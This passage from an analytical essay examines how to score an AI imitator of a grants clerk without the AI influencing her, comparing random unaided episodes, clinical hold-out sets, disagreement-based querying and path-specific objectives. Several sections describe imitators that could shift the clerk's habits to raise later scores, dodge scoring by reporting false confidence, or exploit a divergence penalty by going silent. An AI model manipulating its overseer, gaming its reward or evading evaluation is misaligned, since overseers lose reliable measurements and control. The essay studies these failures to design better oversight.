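Other precautions take more of the clerk's time. Giving her an hour for each unaided file, as Christiano's proposal allows, raises the annual total for 1,000 files from 167 hours to 1,000. Having her answer a whole tree of nested questions alone would take far longer.

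### How small the unaided share can be

Christiano thinks the method could need much less data and withheld help, since the overseer needs little practice and better predictors need fewer labels. *Human in counterfactual loop* adds that many similar systems can share the data, so each might need to collect very little. It also suggests that a strong enough predictor could do without a real overseer and predict what Bob would say if somebody had trained him for the job.

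Semi-supervised learners learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano expects a sophisticated one to need about as much data as a system that uses no labels at all, so a shortage of labels shouldn't rule the method out.

A better predictor has a smaller *a*. An imitator that could already predict grants officers well might have an *a* of 0.04, a hundredth of the earlier figure, which would lower the best *n* for a million episodes from 2,000 to 200. Sharing labels between offices would save more, though an imitator that pooled the decisions of twenty clerks would need some labels from each to learn how they differ.

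However, the office also needs scored episodes to check the imitator, and a strong predictor doesn't reduce that need. If Christiano's 100 labels in ten million decisions contained no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 300,000 serious mistakes. With 2,000 labels and no serious mistakes, the upper limit is 0.15 per cent.

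*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes a way to evaluate a model on both people who received an intervention and people who didn't, by reweighting the first group to resemble the second. An office might be able to use this to get more out of its 1,000 labels. But the imitator's score would again depend on decisions that the drafts had influenced, and any error in the reweighting could reward the imitator for that influence.

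Keeping the clerk in practice may also be harder than Christiano expected. A few decisions a month would remind her what her job is, but may not be enough to maintain her skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did about 47 per cent of examinations without the AI after it arrived, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused the fall, working unaided nearly half the time didn't protect the doctors' skill, so working unaided 0.2 per cent of the time wouldn't protect the clerk's.

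Cutting the share to zero has a further drawback when the system's choices determine what it learns. An insurer can establish fraud with high certainty only by investigating a claim. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that if the insurer investigates only the claims its model selects, learning can become inconsistent, meaning the model may never reach the truth however many claims it processes.

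### What real systems pay

Advertising offers the example with the smallest loss. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where an advertisement needed a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. They multiplied the reserves by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on 22 million result pages over five weeks. The randomised pages showed slightly more advertisements at the top than pages with the ordinary reserves, but clicks and revenue didn't differ significantly.

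Bottou and colleagues could then use the same data to estimate what other reserves would have done. When they ran a second group of pages with reserves about 18 per cent lower, the results closely matched the estimates. The experiment cost so little because a slightly different reserve still works. The clerk's case has no equivalent, because any draft she can read can influence her.

A payment company that blocks every payment its model scores as risky never finds out which of them were legitimate. In Manapat's illustration, the company blocks payments with a risk score above 50 but lets a random 5 per cent of those through, and counts each as 20 when it evaluates or retrains the model. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50 and 5,000 of those go through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraud, the company can estimate that 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. It also loses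 money on 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped.

Microsoft ran a test of this kind on its online sales. According to *Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018), it sampled no more than 3 per cent of transactions for a week and approved every sampled transaction that its systems would ultimately have rejected. It could then see which payments customers disputed.

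These companies get far more from their sacrifices than the grants office would. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that an approved payment shows both what happens after approval and what blocking it would have prevented. Only blocked payments give no feedback, so the company needs to take extra risks only with payments it would otherwise block. The office learns nothing it can use from assisted episodes, which make up 95 per cent of its episodes in the running example.

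To limit the losses, Manapat recommended setting a budget for fraud deliberately let through, perhaps $10,000 a month, and letting through a smaller share of payments as the risk score rises. This also concentrates the sample on the payments the model is least certain about. But a payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of going through has to count as 10,000 payments, and Manapat found that a single such payment could make a 90-day estimate jump. If the grants office cut the unaided share for dangerous projects to one in 1,000, it would score one such project about every 50 years.

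In medicine, the cost is people's health. A hospital that treats patients with high risk scores will prevent some of the illness that the scores predict. If it retrains the model on those patients, the model learns that they were never at much risk. To avoid this, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a hold-out set, a random group of patients whose doctors receive no score. The total cost has the same form as the clerk's,

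k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n others.

Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. In a population with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best hold-out set contains 10,271 women, or 2.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. They didn't have the original patient data, so the estimate relies on published figures and simulated patients. The exact size hardly matters, because a second method gave 13,313 women but changed the expected number of cases by only eight, from 8,172 to 8,164.

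It matters more to the women in the group. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that 15 to 35 of them would develop pre-eclampsia they would have avoided if their doctors had seen a score.

Some hospitals do withhold scores. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* (Coombs, Orlando and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool that predicts which cancer patients will need emergency care within 60 days. The study divided 1,236 patients at the Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah into 603 whose predictions could go to clinicians and 633 held out. The tool rated only 61 of the held-out patients as high risk, so most of that group probably lost very little. The study used the split to evaluate the tool, not to retrain it.

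Withholding advice may sometimes do no harm. Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment's recommendations only in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations didn't make her cash bail decisions more accurate. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a newer trial of the same kind in Utah. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes from a review of the research that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

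These trials show that unaided episodes are also needed to measure c, since an office can find it only by comparing decisions made with and without drafts. If the clerk ignores the drafts, withholding them does no harm, but an imitator scored live would also have little to gain from influencing her. The scoring rule is most attractive where people follow advice that doesn't help them, and it does the most harm where they would have followed good advice.

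### Who goes without help

The people who lose help in an unaided episode aren't necessarily the ones who benefit from the better forecasts. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a conflict between the welfare of each held-out patient and the welfare of all patients. A doctor who has an accurate score ought to use it for the current patient, but if every doctor does so, later versions of the score become less accurate for everyone.

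Clinical trials usually rely on equipoise, a genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that equipoise can't justify a hold-out set for long. Once a hospital has shown that a score helps, it knows that the held-out patients are worse off, and if the score doesn't help, the hospital has no reason to use it. The hospital must therefore justify holding patients out by the need to keep the score accurate, and weigh that need against the harm to those patients.

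Chislett and colleagues compare two real scores. SPARRA predicts emergency admissions over the next year and is only one of many things a family doctor considers. Withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, so a hold-out set may be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts the staff, who may have to act within minutes to save a life. Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out set there a gross violation of research ethics, even if patients agree to it, because people that ill can't consent freely.

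A grants office is much closer to SPARRA, since an applicant who loses a grant can usually apply again. But some applications might be for emergency relief, and managers could reasonably refuse to leave the clerk without help on those. The imitator's drafts on emergency applications, which could do the most harm, would then never be scored. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe the same impasse. If leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, k₁ is infinite, and everyone has to make do with a less accurate score.

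Asking for consent would bias the sample. Under the software's fixed rule, drafts help established organisations that the clerk knows and hurt newcomers. Newcomers who understood this would volunteer to have the clerk work without drafts, and established organisations would decline. The imitator would then have plenty of labels for newcomers and almost none for established organisations.

Another option is to hold out whole hospitals or districts at random. Patients in the same place would then get the same care, although Chislett and colleagues warn of a "postcode lottery" between places. They also warn that secrecy could damage trust. An office could at least publish that a random 5 per cent of applications go to a clerk working without AI, which gives the imitator no information about any particular file.

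The grants office needs only the clerk's decision, so once the comparator has recorded it, the office could open the draft and let her reconsider before the letter goes out. The applicant would then get the help a few minutes late. A hospital lacks this option because it has to wait months to learn whether a held-out patient falls ill, and by then the score is no use to that patient. Reconsidering would take the clerk some extra time, and she might take less care over a first decision that she knew she could change. She would also have seen one more draft, so this wouldn't work during a recovery period.

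## Other ways to keep influence out of the score

The office has other ways besides a random draw to score an imitator on decisions it hasn't influenced. It could use old decisions, ask the clerk only about files on which the imitator is unsure, employ somebody who never sees a draft, or calculate what the clerk would have done without one. These options remove different influences, and each withholds less help than a random draw but has another drawback.

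### Decisions from before the imitator

The easiest option is to train only on decisions the clerk made before the office installed the imitator. Those decisions contain no carry-over, and even an imitator with a cross-episode objective can't change them. This protects the score better than the selection draw does, and the clerk never has to work without help. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 follows the same principle.

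The archive has to predate her use of any AI system, though. If she began asking a chatbot about budgets two years before the imitator arrived, the last two years of the archive can't be used.

The main drawback is that the archived data go out of date. Suppose the archive shows that she approved 60 per cent of some kind of application, but a tighter budget has since lowered her unaided rate to 50 per cent. An imitator that still predicts 0.6 has an excess loss of 0.020 nats per file. An imitator that learned from only 25 new decisions would have about the same excess loss from sampling error, so for this kind of application 25 new decisions are as useful as an archive of 10,000. If her rate had moved by only five points, it would take about 100 new decisions to match the archive.

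Using the imitator can make the archive less relevant, for example if applicants start sending in whatever its drafts favour. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) warn in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that when a learner's output affects the cases it sees next, its period of use may lose all resemblance to its training. Testing on the archive can't detect such changes. If 14 months of "approve" drafts raised the clerk's unaided approval rate on borderline files from 0.6 to 0.908, the imitator's loss on the old files would be exactly what it was on the first day.

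### Asking when the models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's own algorithm keeps learning while it is in use. It either makes a decision itself or asks the person to make it. In the grants office, it would work like this:

1. Engineers list many possible models of the clerk. Each model gives a probability of approval for any file, given everything that has happened so far, and starts with a prior weight.
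2. Whenever the clerk makes a decision, the software multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that decision, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Decisions by the imitator don't change the weights.
3. For each new file, the software ranks the models by weight and keeps the serious ones. A model counts as serious if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
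4. For each possible decision, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any serious model gives. It approves or refuses with those probabilities.
5. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the clerk.

For example, the software might have three models of how she treats a borderline application:

| Model | Weight | Probability of approval | Probability of refusal |
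|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α at 0.1, the software ignores model C. The lowest probabilities among the remaining models are 0.5 for approval and 0.4 for refusal, so the imitator asks her one time in ten. With α at 0.01, the software includes model C, which lowers the minimum probability of approval to 0.1, so the imitator asks her half the time.

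The imitator asks because the models disagree, and they can agree even when her decision is hard to predict. If every serious model gave approval a probability of 0.6, the imitator would approve 60 per cent of such files and never ask.

Taking the lowest probability is a deliberate underestimate. As long as the correct model is among the serious models, the imitator never makes a decision with a higher probability than the clerk would. If the correct model has prior weight W, it stays among them forever with probability at least 1 − α/W.

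The questions also become rarer. Write θₜ for the probability of asking about file t, and |A| for the number of possible decisions. Then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · (24/W + 12) / α³.

The sum covers every file the office will ever receive, so it can be finite only if the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. The imitator may still ask occasionally for as long as it runs.

The paper's main result is about bad events. Let b be the probability that some bad event happens within T files if the clerk decides them all, and let r = (T²s/b)^(1/3) / 3. If the imitator is in charge and the correct model stays among the serious ones, the probability of the event is at most

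T²s / (27 · [ln(r / ln(1 + r))]³).

An event that the clerk would almost never cause is also unlikely to happen under the imitator. The bound goes to zero as b does, but extremely slowly.

These bounds are far too loose to reassure a real office. Suppose the correct model starts with a weight of 0.1 and α is 0.001, which gives it a 99 per cent probability of staying among the serious models. Then s is 504 billion. An office with 20,000 files a year could ask about every file for 25 million years without exceeding the first bound. The second bound is informative about a year's work only if b is below 10^(−2.5 million).

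The algorithm does much better than this in the paper's toy example. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Clients quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The software considers about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three-eighths of the steps involved a request, so it asked her about 4 per cent of requests, close to the grants office's unaided share. But the correct model was among those it considered, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this assumption is often unrealistic. They also say they can't offer general guidance on choosing α.

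### Random questions or informative ones

Cohen had sketched a simpler version in his 2019 exchange with Dai. The AI would keep a weighted set of programs that might describe how people choose actions. If it expected to learn more than a fixed amount from the next human action, it would let people choose, and otherwise it would imitate them. Dai noticed that this closely resembled the counterfactual oracle, except that expected information, rather than a random draw, determined when people stepped in. He was unsure which was better.

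Informative questions are much better than the selection draw at finding rare problems. Suppose two models of the clerk have equal weight. One gives dangerous projects a 0.02 probability of approval and the other gives them 0.6. The lower probabilities are 0.02 for approval and 0.4 for refusal, which add up to 0.42, so the imitator asks the clerk about 58 per cent of these projects. With α at 0.001, the software drops the second model after she has refused eight of them. At 20 dangerous projects a year, that takes about eight months. The selection draw scores about one such project a year, so it would need eight years to collect eight labels.

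However, the imitator asks the person only when at least one of the models it takes seriously includes danger as a factor. If they all leave it out, their predictions agree and she never hears about the problem. A random draw would eventually expose the mistake because it doesn't depend on the imitator's uncertainty.

Choosing the questions this way also gives up Christiano's guarantee, because the files she decides are no longer a random sample of all files. The imitator's error rate on them might be higher or lower than its error rate on the rest. And if a trained neural network estimated its own uncertainty, it could avoid being scored by reporting confidence. I think an office that used informative questions should therefore also keep a small random draw.

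### A clerk who returns after a long absence

When the imitator asks for a decision, the clerk doesn't see its guess. But she can infer from being asked that the models disagree, and she may look harder at the file as a result. If files are chosen at random instead, she learns nothing about a file from being asked to decide it.

She may also have been away from the work for weeks. Dai pointed out in 2019 that an imitation could run much faster than people, so they couldn't see everything it had seen. Cohen replied that people could review past actions and observations before choosing, even if they had time for only the last hundred or so. In the grants office, she would read a hundred of the imitator's decisions just before making one that the software will learn from. If she infers from them that the office now funds marine research, her answer will partly reflect the imitator's past behaviour.

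Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's main result deals with part of this problem. It compares the imitator with a clerk who decides every file herself and is also influenced by her own past decisions. If the imitator's decisions resemble hers, its record should affect her roughly as her own would have. But the result requires what the paper calls fairness, meaning that she and the world react to a decision the same way whoever made it.

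Loss of skill violates fairness. A clerk stays in practice by checking a hundred budgets herself, but not by reading a hundred of the imitator's decisions, even if the decisions are identical. In the 2019 exchange, Dai suggested telling the models whether a person had chosen the previous action, and Cohen agreed that they might as well see the whole record of who chose what. This would help the imitator predict a clerk who is out of practice, but it wouldn't restore her skill. Her decisions would still depend on that record, which fairness rules out.

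Asking her several questions in a row might help, because the first few files in each run could serve as a short recovery period. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an earlier system that starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts people less often.

### An optimizer held close to an imitator

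An office might also want more than imitation. It could train the system to earn thank-you notes from applicants, and penalise it for straying too far from what an imitator of the clerk would do. Companies train language models similarly, with a penalty based on the KL divergence. This is the average, over the system's actions, of the log ratio of the probability the system gives an action to the probability the imitator gives it.

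*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even if the imitator is very good. A careful imitator can't rule out behaviour it has no evidence about, especially simple behaviour in a new situation. For example, an imitator that has never seen a disaster-relief application might give a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the clerk approving them all. A system that seeks thank-you notes could then approve every one for a total penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The total stays the same however many applications arrive, because after the first few approvals the imitator predicts more.

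Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent of pairs. The 10-nat teacher also moved towards silence, but less completely. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the 10-nat teacher probably diverged from real people by more than 10 nats, although it stayed within 10 nats of the original model.

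Cohen and Hutter argue that imitating people is probably safe, but an optimizer kept close to an imitator is a different system. The 2025 paper's remedy is to measure the optimizer's divergence from the algorithm that uses the lowest probabilities given by any serious model. As long as the correct model is among the serious ones, these probabilities never exceed the person's own, so a system within 10 nats of that algorithm is also within 10 nats of the person.

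Nobody knows how to run that algorithm at the scale of a language model, and the experiment didn't test the remedy. A group of separately trained networks could stand in for the serious models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. Cohen was less cautious in 2019, when he told Dai that a poor estimate of when to ask would make the system less efficient but not unsafe. The later view seems right to me, because if the estimate misses the one model that predicts a refusal, the imitator approves the file without asking.

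### People who never use the system

A second clerk who never sees a draft would need no recovery period. If the office scored the imitator only on the second clerk's files, the imitator would also gain little from influencing the first clerk, even if it planned across episodes.

The drawback is that the imitator copies the second clerk instead of the first. If the second clerk approves borderline applications with probability 0.5 and the first with probability 0.6, forecasts of the first clerk's decisions are worse by 0.020 nats per file, about the same as with an archive that is ten points out of date. An office that wants one consistent standard might be happy to imitate several people who work without AI, but one that employs the first clerk for her unusual knowledge of marine research would lose the knowledge it was trying to copy.

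The two clerks also must not discuss cases, because the drafts can then influence the second clerk through the first. Even if they never speak, applicants respond to what the office funds, which changes the files both clerks receive.

A control group also helps measure carry-over. Suppose the first clerk's unaided approval rate rises from 0.60 to 0.71 over three months while the second clerk's rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The extra ten points are probably due to the drafts. This difference would be about 3.2 standard errors with 1,000 files for each of the four rates, but only 1.6 with 250. The office couldn't tell from more files whether one clerk simply changed her mind, so it would need several people in each group.

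A similar but less demanding method is to rotate imitators between clerks, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike called context swapping. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that each learner eventually returns to people it has already influenced, so rotation weakens the incentive to influence them but doesn't remove it. When they reran the simulated news recommender, rotation slowed the change in users' preferences at first but increased it in the end, because a more accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

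### Calculating what she would have done

The remaining option is to leave the clerk's drafts on her screen and calculate what she would have done without them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that does this. It learns how the world responds to its answers and uses this to build an imaginary "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would score best there and gives that answer in the real world. Erasures happen only in the planning world, so nobody goes without help.

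Holtman's approach also lets engineers set how many steps ahead a system plans. They could then design in an episode-only objective, and the office wouldn't have to hope that training produced one. But this works only for a system with a separate planner, and an ordinary neural network has no such setting.

The oracle has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, but in the real world the screen is never blank. Holtman describes the random erasures of the original counterfactual oracle as a kind of exploration that solves this problem. He also suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since such an answer is as uninformative as a blank screen.

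A calculation for the clerk shows how much depends on the model. Suppose the office shows her random drafts on borderline files and finds that she approves 80 per cent after "approve" and 30 per cent after "refuse". If she follows both words equally often, with probability f, and otherwise decides with her unaided probability p₀, then

f + (1 − f)p₀ = 0.8 and (1 − f)p₀ = 0.3.

Subtracting gives f = 0.5, and so p₀ = 0.6. The office has recovered her unaided approval rate without a single unaided episode.

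Now suppose she follows "refuse" nine times in ten and "approve" only half the time. Her true unaided approval rate is still 0.6, so she approves 80 per cent of files after "approve" and 6 per cent after "refuse". The same equations give f = 0.74 and p₀ = 0.23 instead of 0.6. The model fits the assisted data perfectly, so more assisted episodes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, but about 25 unaided files probably would.

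Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use a similar calculation to stop a system from gaining reward by changing people over time. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate for the worse and its desired state is hard to specify. Users' preferences are their main example, and the clerk's habits would also qualify. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To compute this reward, the system replaces the delicate part with an estimate of what it would have been under some default action.

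They suggest three ways to make this estimate. The most principled is to simulate what would have happened under a trusted default policy, such as showing no drafts. If that is too hard, engineers can write a rule for how the clerk's habits normally change, or assume those habits stay as they are now.

An imitator might state 0.9 on borderline files so that the clerk eventually becomes easier to forecast. A path-specific objective that holds her habits fixed scores the imitator as if she still approved with probability 0.6, however long the drafts continue. The exaggeration therefore adds 0.311 nats of expected loss on every such file and never improves a later score. Unlike the selection draw, this objective removes the reward for carry-over even if the imitator cares about later episodes.

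But the clerk can still drift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt warn that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. In their recommender simulation, path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. The clerk's approval rate also rose under honest forecasts and a fixed drafting rule, so she probably isn't stable in this sense.

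Experiments can't fully replace the causal model either. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments can't identify path-specific effects over more than one step without further assumptions. For example, the selection draw can show what the clerk does without today's draft, but not what she would do without last year's.

### The options compared

| Method | Influence it removes | Main cost | What it assumes |
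|---|---|---|---|
| Random unaided episodes | The current draft's | Help withheld at random | No carry-over, and an imitator with an episode-only objective |
| Decisions from before the imitator | The current draft's, and carry-over | Forecasts go out of date | The clerk and her files change little |
| Asking when models disagree | The current draft's, except for what the question reveals | The clerk's time, and computation that isn't yet practical | One model is correct, and it doesn't matter who made earlier decisions |
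| A clerk who never sees drafts | The current draft's, and direct carry-over | The imitator copies somebody else | The two clerks stay apart |
| A planning world with a blank screen | The current draft's | Errors in the learned model | The model predicts unaided decisions it has never observed |
| A path-specific objective | The incentive to change her, but not accidental drift | Building a causal model of her habits | The model is accurate and side effects are harmless |
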